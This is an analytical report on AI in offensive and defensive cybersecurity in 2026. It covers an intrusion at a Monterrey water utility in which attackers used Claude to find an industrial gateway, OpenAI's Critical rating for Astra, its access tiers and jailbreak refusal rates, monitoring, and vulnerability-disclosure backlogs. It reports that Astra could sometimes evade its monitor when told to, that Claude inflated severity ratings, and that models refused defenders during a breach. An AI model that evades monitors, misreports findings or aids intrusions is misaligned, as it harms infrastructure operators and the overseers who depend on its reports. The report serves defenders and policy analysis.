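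These results matter because a lack of knowledge has been an important limit on attackers. The security company Kaspersky examined recent attacks on industrial sites and described many as "timid, lazy, or clumsy", according to Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026). At one food plant, an attacker changed the password on the central controller, locking out the operators. In another case, an attacker erased a controller's settings. Both actions are disruptive, but neither requires understanding the process the controller runs. There is no documented use of AI in either attack. A model that can read a manufacturer's manuals and explain how a plant works could give attackers much of the knowledge they have lacked.

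### The Monterrey water utility

Attackers have already used a model in this way against a real operator, a water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. An unidentified group got into the utility's network in January 2026, during a campaign against several Mexican government organisations that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the company Gambit Security uncovered the campaign and asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to assess the danger to the utility's control systems.

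The attackers used Claude for most of the technical work and also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Dragos analysed 350 files and other traces from the intrusion, and Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026) reports that the vast majority were malicious scripts written by AI. WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* adds that the models helped the attackers explore the compromised office systems, build tools, try to obtain passwords and move between machines.

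In the office network, Claude found a server that acted as a gateway to industrial systems. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that nobody had given the model any background on industrial control, yet it correctly identified what the server was and classed it as an important target because it might lead to the utility's equipment. Claude then studied the manufacturer's documentation and tried many likely passwords, none of which worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attackers got into the operational side, so the phrase "strike on water infrastructure" in the Small Wars Journal headline overstates what is known to have happened.

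The attempt failed at a password prompt, which is reassuring for operators who have changed the default passwords on their industrial gateways. But Claude had identified the most important machine and worked out how it operated, and Kaspersky found that many attackers lack this knowledge. The attempt also took place before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so a group trying the same thing today could have a considerably more capable model.

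### Have attackers used the three kinds of flaw?

No AI-assisted attack on an infrastructure operator is publicly known to have used a virtual machine escape or a flaw in a database engine. The evidence on local privilege escalation is less certain. IANS Research's *Hackers Used Anthropic’s Claude to Target Mexican Water Utility, Researchers Say* (2026) lists privilege escalation among the tasks the attackers carried out with Claude during the Mexican campaign, but it does not explain how they did it. They may have used a known kernel flaw, or they may equally have found an administrator's password or taken advantage of a badly configured machine, which would give them the same rights without a kernel flaw.

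Investigators could also have missed something. The exploit for the XFS flaw left no trace in the kernel's log, and a customer might see nothing in its own records if another customer sharing the machine escaped onto the host. AI's part in the Monterrey attack is unusually clear because many of the attackers' scripts survived. A more careful group would leave less evidence, and many victims never publish what happened to them.

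Still, the simplest explanation is that attackers rarely need such flaws. The NCSC's November account of a marked rise in AI-driven attacks describes criminals combining software written for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. According to Martin, the tools these agents use gave attackers no capability that a typical attacker would lack. One such package, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission.

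Models capable of more advanced attacks may still use an easy way in. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most cases they used basic methods such as exposed passwords and keys. An operator that fixed every kernel flaw but left a working password in a public file would still be easy to attack.

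In November 2026, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecast AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, and blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations with old weaknesses that AI can now find and exploit. The centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed vulnerabilities that organisations had tolerated for too long, according to Martin, so the forecast does not depend on new kinds of attack. The NCSC's response to the Zero Energy results, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, warned that the models' progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations."

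## Company risk thresholds and limits on access

Both versions of Astra took over Zero Energy with their safeguards off. Thesis9 points out that this result does not show a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. How much of a model's ability customers can use depends on its developer, which decides whether to release the model, who may use it and which requests to block.

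Some developers write rules in advance that define a dangerous level of ability, known as a threshold, and the protections the company must have once a model reaches it. Publishing a threshold beforehand makes it harder for the company to adjust it to suit a launch date, but the company still judges whether its own model has reached it.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI first published its rules, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. The framework's highest level for cybersecurity is Critical, and the one below is High. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, with no human help, find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and build working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that it can devise a new kind of attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish, "given only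 a high level desired goal".

A Critical rating requires OpenAI to have stronger safeguards, both during development and before release, but does not forbid release. To judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, the company considers three kinds of catastrophe: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. For each, it assesses how much the model would reduce the skill, time, money or effort an attacker needs.

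### From warning to release in 27 days

OpenAI had expected rapid progress. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), it reported that its models' score on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. This standard is precautionary, because the company starts protecting the model before it has proved the danger. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's network access and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. It also strengthened the protection of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model,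 because a thief who copied them could run Astra without the company's checks on users. OpenAI had already tightened its internal safeguards after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, and paused some training for two weeks to do so.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later. OpenAI says the final decision was internal, made by the company's leadership after its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation.

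OpenAI soon rated more models Critical. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a version of Astra trained for security work on 5 November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November, were also rated Critical for cybersecurity. At least four models therefore reached OpenAI's highest level within eleven weeks, and the label does not indicate how much more dangerous the later ones are than the first.

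### Does Astra fit the definition?

OpenAI's main evidence was its two tests without expert advice. In these, Astra built a root exploit for a hardened kernel and an exploit chain that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. In Irregular's testing, the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets, but Irregular still concluded that its offensive use "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems".

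Both findings can be true because there is no fixed standard for "hardened" and Astra worked under different conditions. OpenAI let it read published research on the web, while Irregular gave it no access to the public internet.

Irregular's results show that Astra does not break such a target every time, but they don't show that it never can. OpenAI writes that its experts supervised "several" long evaluations on real targets but describes only two. If there were others, Astra may have failed in some of them, so its success rate is unknown.

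It is harder to say whether two successes amount to "many hardened real-world critical systems", because OpenAI does not give a number for "many" or explain which systems are critical. Browsers and operating systems probably qualify because they run on a huge number of machines, but they do not represent every system an attacker might target. For example, OpenAI has not reported a similar test against a hypervisor, so the rating is little evidence of whether Astra could escape from a virtual machine at a large cloud provider.

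OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains the rating more plainly, as meaning that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step", given the right tools and access. This standard is easier to meet because it leaves out "critical" and "all severity levels". Astra's published results support the plainer version well. They seem a little weak as evidence for a strict reading of the first condition, though OpenAI may have unpublished evidence. The second condition had less support in September, mainly from Irregular's tests of long attacks, but Zero Energy has since strengthened the case considerably.

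The boundary between High and Critical is also blurred. On 10 August, OpenAI rated its security model GPT-5.6-Cyber as High. By then the company had used it to find over 400 flaws that could lead to privilege escalation in one popular operating-system kernel, and three critical flaws in a popular database, including one that let an attacker run code on the server remotely. The difference from Critical presumably lies in how much the model could do without human direction and how well protected its targets were. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, another High model, built working exploits for 166 Linux flaws in the same set-up in which GPT-6 Cyber exploited 948. An attacker needs only one exploit that works on a shared Linux machine, so the machine's owner should take little reassurance from a High rating.

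A Critical rating brings delay and expense, so a company that rates its own models might be tempted to rate them low. OpenAI accepted the delay and expense, but it also sells security services, and a frightening rating can help sell them. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI regards those sales as a critical source of revenue. This incentive is a reason to want outside tests. AISI's results also support the Critical rating, so the incentive is not a good reason to dismiss it.

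### How Google and Anthropic have drawn the line

Under the September 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches a cyber threshold if it gives attackers enough extra help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. OpenAI's Critical threshold describes only what the model can do, so a model could meet one threshold but not the other. For example, if a free model could already do everything Astra can, Astra would still meet OpenAI's definition but would give attackers hardly any extra help.

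The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold. The company committed to studying whether its models could greatly enhance or automate sophisticated attacks, and to considering giving access in stages. Both companies wrote these rules before Mythos Preview existed and may have changed them since.

When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, its main stated reason was to let defenders start securing important software before similar models became widely available. It began with a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues compare such models with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers helped attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but later became an essential tool for defenders. The researchers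 expect AI models to follow the same course, with a dangerous period first in which attackers could gain more than defenders if developers release models carelessly.

### Different access for different users

OpenAI instead released Astra to the public but trained it to refuse many security requests. It gives approved defenders more access through a programme called Daybreak, which has two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models, including Astra, with fewer restrictions on defensive work such as finding flaws, investigating break-ins and checking fixes. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security research, which will also help with more dangerous work.

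Applicants must prove their identity, accept limits on what they may do and make legal declarations about their work. OpenAI also monitors their use. Approved customers did not all get Astra's advanced abilities at once. Forlini reports that OpenAI started with a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI would not name the organisations. It planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue after seeing how this group used the model. It released GPT-6 Cyber in a similar way in November, starting with selected Daybreak Red customers. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the limit to concern that the model could make attacks much more powerful if misused.

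OpenAI has measured how often its models complete security requests at different levels of access.

| Kind of request | Ordinary access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a proof of concept for a flaw | GPT-6 Astra 2.4% | GPT-6 Astra 92% | Not reported |
| Simulating an attack to test an organisation's defences | GPT-6 Astra 7.4% | GPT-6 Astra 76.9% | Not reported |
| Advanced work, such as building exploit chains | GPT-5.6 Sol 1.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol 2.0%, GPT-6 Astra 3.5% | GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0% |

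The level of access matters far more than the choice between Sol and Astra. With ordinary access, Astra almost never writes a proof of concept, but with Daybreak Blue it nearly always does. An attacker might therefore gain more by stealing an approved customer's account than by waiting for the next model. OpenAI plans for the threat of compromised trusted-user accounts, and since 1 September it has required individual Daybreak customers to log in with a physical security key.

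### Refusals and monitoring

A jailbreak is a request designed to get round a model's refusals. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This probably exaggerates Astra's advantage. OpenAI explains in the system card that AI attackers produced the fixed set of jailbreaks by trying to beat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. However, half of the jailbreaks came from an attacker whose work OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra is less likely to have simply learned to recognise them.

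Refusing 91.5% of requests would not on its own stop a persistent user. If each jailbreak attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time (1 − 0.915^20). In practice, the attempts would not be independent, because a model that refuses one request will probably refuse similar ones. One harmful answer is also far less than a working exploit, and repeated attempts may draw attention to the account.

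OpenAI adds several safeguards to catch what the model fails to refuse. One system monitors patterns inside the model as it writes and can pause an answer while a second system checks it. Others scan conversations and look for misuse afterwards. Astra also refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky. In OpenAI's tests of the model and safeguards together, previously reported cyber jailbreaks did not produce a qualifying exploit on ExploitBench. But new searches found jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and OpenAI added protections against them.

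The company does not expect to find every weakness. It thinks any model of this kind will probably have some jailbreaks that work on many different requests, so it tries to make them slow and expensive to find. Jailbreak resistance can also decline from one model to the next, as OpenAI found with the GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI adjusted the models' refusals, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes this as only a partial remedy.

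Refusals also don't stop a model from attacking a system unprompted. To guard against this, OpenAI monitors Astra's actions and written reasoning, both inside the company and in most uses outside it. People can stop suspicious work inside the company, and an automatic system can pause or end it elsewhere. OpenAI warns that harm could occur before the monitor intervenes. It also found that Astra could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to, although in ordinary tests Astra kept to its limits better than Sol. Mowshowitz argues that monitoring written reasoning has lost, or will soon lose, most of its value where it matters most, but he accepts that monitoring that also covers the model's actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

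### Testing by governments

In August, OpenAI promised to have government agencies and AI safety organisations test Astra. AISI's evaluations in the OpenAI system card cover the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend, and how easily people can monitor its reasoning. Irregular ran the outside tests of cyber ability in the card.

AISI tested the cyber abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. The tests ended on 13 November, OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and AISI published its findings on 1 December. OpenAI could have seen the results before deciding to release the model, but four days would have left little time to change the safeguards if the tests had revealed a serious problem. The public, including cloud providers and utilities that might have wanted to prepare, learned of the results two weeks after the release.

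Government testing of this kind can still be valuable, because a government knows things about real attackers that a company does not and has no product to sell. But testing a model does not by itself give a government the power to stop its release, and OpenAI presents the decision to release Astra as its own.

### What restriction costs defenders

Defenders and attackers often need the same help. A maintainer who receives a report of a flaw may want a proof of concept to check whether the flaw is real and how urgent it is. Astra will almost never write one for users with ordinary access. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Before Astra's release, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards would at first cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" and might interrupt long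 tasks unrelated to security.

These delays matter most during an attack. According to Forlini, Hugging Face's staff tried to use Anthropic's models to deal with the July break-in, but the models refused, and the company says it had to use an open Chinese model instead. An approval process does little for an organisation that first learns it needs approval during an emergency.

Users who get access can benefit greatly. Jared Atkinson, the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, says that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to complete some tasks that earlier models had failed to complete over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI published his comment to promote the model, so it probably describes one of the better cases. SpecterOps is also a specialist security company, which makes it easy to approve for such a programme.

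A small clinic is unlikely to apply for access, and it has nobody who could use the model if it did. OpenAI has tried to reach such organisations indirectly. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a scheme in which approved security companies build Daybreak models into their own products and services, so the clinic could benefit through its supplier. OpenAI's *Daybreak* also advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders. The scheme also gives more people some form of access to the models, so the suppliers have to guard their accounts as carefully as OpenAI does.

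### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the biggest problem for restricting access. Their developers cannot check who downloads them, monitor how they are used or withdraw them later. If an open model can do the same work as a restricted one, the restriction mainly inconveniences people who follow the rules.

Open models do not seem to be many months behind restricted ones. In July 2026, three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, researchers reported that agents running on the open model Kimi K3 had found zero-days in Redis and built a working exploit. This shows that an attacker no longer needed a restricted model for some of this kind of work, although one success against one program does not show that Kimi K3 equalled Mythos Preview, which had exploited several operating systems and browsers.

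The value of restricting access to a model depends on how many flaws defenders can fix before open models can find them. Anthropic allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw to the software's developers and publishing the details. If the developers take all of that time to write a fix, and an open model that can find the same flaw appears six months after the report, defenders have about six weeks to install the fix. If the open model appears after four months, attackers can find the flaw before a fix exists.

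This is a strong argument against relying on restriction permanently, but a much weaker one against using it for a few months. Even a short head start lets defenders repair the most exposed systems first, while attackers without access to the best models have to use weaker ones. Defenders will not all benefit equally. A large cloud provider that can update its hosts without stopping customers' machines could make good use of a few months, but a water company that has to interrupt its service to test an update might still be vulnerable when the open models arrive.

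## Finding and fixing flaws before attackers use them

A head start of a few months helps defenders only as far as they can fix flaws in that time. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), progress in software security used to depend on how quickly people could find new vulnerabilities, but now depends on how quickly they can verify, report and fix the ones AI finds.

### From discovery to an installed fix

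When a model reports a possible flaw, somebody has to reproduce it, check whether it is already known and judge how much harm it could do. A model can help by supplying a working demonstration, and Red Hat uses AI tools to sort the reports it receives. But Anthropic (2026), on its dashboard of running totals, describes human review as the step that limits how many flaws it can report. Six outside security firms do most of that review.

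The finder then reports the flaw privately to the software's maintainers. By convention, the finder publishes the details 90 days after discovering the flaw, or about 45 days after a fix if one comes sooner. If maintainers finish a fix on day 20, the finder publishes them around day 65. The deadline discourages maintainers from ignoring a report, and the delay after the fix gives users time to install it.

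Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average. That average could only include flaws that had already been fixed, so the true figure is probably higher. A model can draft a fix quickly, but somebody who knows the project has to check that it works and breaks nothing else. PostgreSQL's August fix for its replication flaw, for example, could make a server refuse legitimate connections. Anthropic's researchers wrote the patches for their first AI-found flaws by hand, and the company has since been trying to automate that work.

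For a Linux flaw, each distribution then has to adapt the fix to the versions it supports, test it and package it before administrators can install it. AI might speed up the testing, but a hospital would still find it inconvenient to restart its systems. A cloud service has an advantage because the company that fixes its software often runs it too, and can protect every customer without waiting for them to act.

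### What the programmes have delivered

Anthropic's Project Glasswing includes a search for flaws in open-source software. OpenAI and Trail of Bits run a similar programme, Patch the Planet, as part of Daybreak. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* explains that security engineers review the models' findings before maintainers see them, then help write patches and tests. Maintainers had accepted 37 patches by the time Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) appeared in June.

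By the autumn, both programmes had much larger totals. The figures for Patch the Planet come from Trail of Bits.

| Stage | Project Glasswing, open-source search (2 November) | Patch the Planet (late October) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by models | 37,966 | Not published |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 1,357 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 2,036 |
| Fixed by the project | 629 | 466 |
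| Fix installed by users | Not measured | Not measured |

Some reports in the Glasswing column skipped review by an outside firm. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports directly to maintainers, sometimes at the maintainers' request, and some of these may be false alarms. The outside firms confirmed 6,009 findings but had reported only 1,862 of them. Some of the rest are duplicates or bugs that maintainers would not fix, but Anthropic says many are real flaws that nobody has had time to report.

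The backlog of reported but unfixed flaws is growing. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) listed 1,596 flaws reported and 97 fixed as of 22 May. Over the next 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers fixed about three. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the rest, even if Anthropic stopped searching. This is a rough estimate, since some reports need no fix and Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers make quietly.

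Maintainers have fixed 23% of the bugs reported through Patch the Planet, compared with 12% for Glasswing. Supplying a patch with the report probably helps. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because projects can apply to join Patch the Planet, and those that do presumably have time to deal with the results. The bugs also differ in importance. A large share of those on Trail of Bits' public list are in Scapy, a tool for creating and inspecting network traffic, and many of them only stop it from recording. Fixing one of these protects a shared cloud much less than fixing a flaw in KVM.

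OpenAI's totals for Daybreak's open-source work are 1,885 issues, 661 patches written and 458 accepted. These are so close to Trail of Bits' figures that they must largely cover the same work, so adding the two sets together would count most fixes twice. The totals also don't show how many of the patches for OpenAI's 948 kernel flaws have been installed on users' machines.

Companies fix their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. OpenAI reports that people have marked more than 70,000 findings from its scanner, Codex Security, as fixed, and that an automatic check has marked over 500,000. Scanner findings can be trivial, so the number of serious flaws is probably far smaller. The programmes'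 worst delays are in open-source projects that the large clouds rely on, where volunteers do much of the work.

### What maintainers and critics object to

Anthropic acknowledges that maintainers were receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated reports before it sent its own. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

Another complaint is about the quality of the findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer program curl, received five findings from Mythos Preview. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Anthropic's outside firms, by contrast, confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. Five reports are too few to contradict that rate, but it counts duplicates and bugs that the maintainers won't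 fix as valid, so a valid finding can still waste a maintainer's time.

Garrity also found that Claude overstates severity. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. In the outside firms' early results, reviewers checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical and agreed with that rating for 62.4%. So anyone using headline counts of serious flaws to plan repairs should probably first reduce those counts by a third to a half.

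In September, Garrity could not reconcile Anthropic's totals either. The dashboard reported 421 patched flaws, but the company's list of individual findings showed 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but anyone could check the mismatch. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

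In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details. Anthropic now publishes the details of flaws whose disclosure period has ended, which partly addresses the complaint about trust, but most of the reported flaws still have no patch.

Maintainers can also welcome AI-assisted reports. Trail of Bits displays a comment from one maintainer whose project received reports of nine new vulnerabilities in four days, and who considered them better than any other reports that year. Trail of Bits naturally chose favourable comments, but this one suggests that careful human review can remove much of the burden on maintainers.

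### The patch gap

Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to learn what was wrong. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives figures from the security company Rapid7 for July to September 2026. Attackers began exploiting high-severity flaws an average of three days after disclosure, and 71% of the exploitation that Rapid7 tracked occurred within a week. An organisation that installs updates once a month leaves a new flaw open for about 15 days on average. With weekly updates, the average is three and a half days, slightly longer than the attackers' three-day average.

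Rapid7's average covers only flaws that attackers used, and there were 43 new ones that quarter. Most flaws never reach that list. Of the 43, 34 required neither a login nor any action by a user, so at most nine could have been local privilege escalations or virtual machine escapes that start from an account. Administrators with limited time should usually fix internet-facing programs first. A company that rents accounts or virtual machines to strangers needs a different order, because its attackers already have the access that privilege escalations and escapes require.

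The gap can begin before a fix exists. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer who found that his agents could locate an unpublished flaw once he knew roughly what it was about. Open-source projects often share news of a flaw under an embargo, an agreement to keep it secret until everyone has a fix ready. If agents can find the flaw from a rumour, the embargo has to be shorter or involve fewer people, and either change leaves some distributions with less time to prepare.

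Distributions that support old versions for years leave most of the software unchanged, because their users want stability, and copy in selected fixes, a practice called backporting. Engineers may overlook a fix if nobody has marked it as a security fix. Two of the flaws the model used in the Trail of Bits escape test were still present in Debian 12 for this reason.

Unmarked fixes are not especially rare. In May, 10 of the 75 serious Glasswing flaws that maintainers had fixed had no public advisory. A model can read every change to a large project to look for forgotten security fixes, which a person is unlikely to do. Distributions could run the same search and backport any fixes it finds, although each change would still need testing. Trail of Bits instead recommends using distributions that update quickly, which makes sense for a developer's computer but is harder for a utility.

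### Defences that do not depend on one patch

Some defences reduce the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet. A minimal hypervisor such as Firecracker gives attackers fewer ways to escape a guest virtual machine, but it does not protect against flaws in the host's kernel, such as PwnEscape.

Switching off unneeded features works similarly at every layer, and was the recommended stopgap for Januscape. But someone has to know which features are unneeded, and some of the riskiest code handles things every customer needs, such as networking. Disabling the faulty code can also remove something people rely on, as with Dirty Frag.

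Memory-safe languages prevent most buffer overflows and use-after-free errors. About two thirds of the 95 CVE records on Anthropic's dashboard on 2 November were for memory errors, which gives some idea of how much these languages would help. The proportion among all flaws may be lower, because memory errors are the easiest kind for a model to confirm.

The remaining third includes failures that no programming language would prevent. One flaw let outsiders get administrator rights in the chat program Rocket.Chat without logging in. Another, in the container software runc, let a malicious container image write to the host's files. Memory errors can also survive in the few places where a programmer has to turn the language's protection off. The list includes CVE-2026-5747, the Firecracker flaw that AWS had thanked Anthropic for, and which Claude found, according to the dashboard. Firecracker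 is written in Rust, yet this flaw in an optional feature let a guest cause a write outside the permitted memory. Rewriting old C code also takes years and can introduce new logic errors.

A tenant with sensitive data can rent an entire physical machine, so an attacker who escapes from a virtual machine elsewhere in the cloud lands on a different host. This is probably the simplest protection against virtual machine escape, but it costs more, and the tenant still shares the provider's login systems, network and management software. It would not have protected Cosmos DB databases from that service's flaws, because the machines that failed belonged to Microsoft.

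Least privilege means giving each program and account only the access its job requires. At Railway, a stricter limit on the build servers' credential would have closed one route to other customers' secrets. In the Trail of Bits test, AppArmor blocked one of the agent's attempts, but the agent later attacked the kernel, which enforces AppArmor's restrictions. Least privilege may therefore only delay an attacker who can exploit kernel flaws.

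Delaying an attacker helps if someone is monitoring the system, since monitoring can reveal repeated crashes, unusual network connections or the use of a stolen key. Monitoring does not prevent the first theft, and it misses attacks that leave no trace in the logs, such as the XFS exploit. For AI agents, Trail of Bits suggests limiting how long each one can run and starting every session in a fresh environment. An agent that needs 12 hours to find a way out is then much less likely to succeed in a two-hour session, unless it can save notes for later sessions.

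### Proofs that a computer can check

Testing and patching remove flaws one at a time, while formal verification tries to rule out a whole kind of flaw by proving mathematically that a program cannot fail in a certain way. This has taken too much work for most software. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

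Language models are better suited to writing proofs than to most other work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a model's mistakes in a proof do little harm, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. People do not have to trust the model or read its proof, but they still need to read the statement it proves, because a correct proof of the wrong statement offers no protection.

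In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after finding and fixing bugs. The proofs total 180 million lines, an average of nearly 1.5 million per library (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). They are about the compiled code that the processor runs, so they would also expose a mistake the compiler had introduced. AWS's proof for its isolation engine, by contrast, has to assume that the compiler works correctly.

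EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 small test programs, each of which feeds data into part of a library. For any input under 64 MB, the test program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee does not extend to applications that use the libraries in other ways, so it does not show that all 123 libraries are secure.

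The proofs also assume a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a processor design that few cloud servers use. Versions that run on Intel, AMD or Arm processors would need separate proofs. Each test program does one thing at a time, so the proofs do not rule out the timing errors that cause many kernel flaws. A program that never crashes can still expose one tenant's records to another. Proving that it won't requires an exact statement of who may see what, and a large cloud service may not have one.

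In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois, a company that sells verification, argues that proofs could eventually replace the race to patch. That seems plausible for small components with a clear purpose, such as the code that reads a file format or keeps guests' memory separate. For the whole of Linux or PostgreSQL, it is still far off, though October's result makes it less so than it looked a year ago.

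### Who gains, and when

Defenders may have the advantage in the long run because they can search their code before releasing it, while attackers have to wait until afterwards, and a single fix can protect every user of a program. Writing for Google in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expects AI to become part of software development and make code harder to exploit than ever. He warns that a dangerous period will come first, while attackers can use the same tools to find flaws that remain in old software. Carlini and colleagues, who compared AI models with fuzzers, expect much the same sequence.

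How much defenders gain from fixing flaws depends largely on whether the supply of flaws runs low. Different searchers seem to find the same ones. More than a dozen people and groups received credit for one PostgreSQL flaw, and Garrity counted 18 Glasswing findings that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Where searches overlap, a defender's fix often removes a flaw that an attacker would have found.

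But attackers need only one flaw. Suppose maintainers fixed 90% of the 948 kernel flaws that OpenAI found for $1.2 million, and an attacker's identical search found only the other 95. The average cost per flaw would rise from about $1,270 to about $12,600, which many criminal groups could afford. If maintainers fixed 99%, the average would be well over $100,000. Defenders therefore get most of the benefit only once nearly all the flaws are fixed, and cheaper models would reduce that benefit in the meantime.

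So far in 2026, the discovery of vulnerabilities has grown much more visibly than their exploitation. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly CVE disclosures have doubled this year and that half of the flaws AI discovered allow remote code execution. Yet VulnCheck found in July that attackers had exploited only 1% of AI-discovered flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Rapid7 found that 8% of the threat reports it tracked from July to September involved AI in an operational role, with people still choosing the targets.

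These low figures probably understate the use of AI, though they are reassuring about the past few months. Investigators can rarely tell whether a model wrote an exploit, and attackers who find a flaw with AI have no reason to say so. The NCSC reports a marked rise in AI-driven attacks starting in September, so a report on the third quarter would have covered only the beginning. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is already measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Google has also identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google may have prevented that by finding it first.

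On this evidence, the dangerous period has begun, although the worst predictions for it have not come true. It will probably end much sooner for large cloud providers than for utilities that can rarely restart their controllers. AI also now writes a great deal of new software. Kleppmann would accept such code if the AI also proved it correct, but developers who release it unchecked will add new flaws while maintainers are still fixing the old ones.
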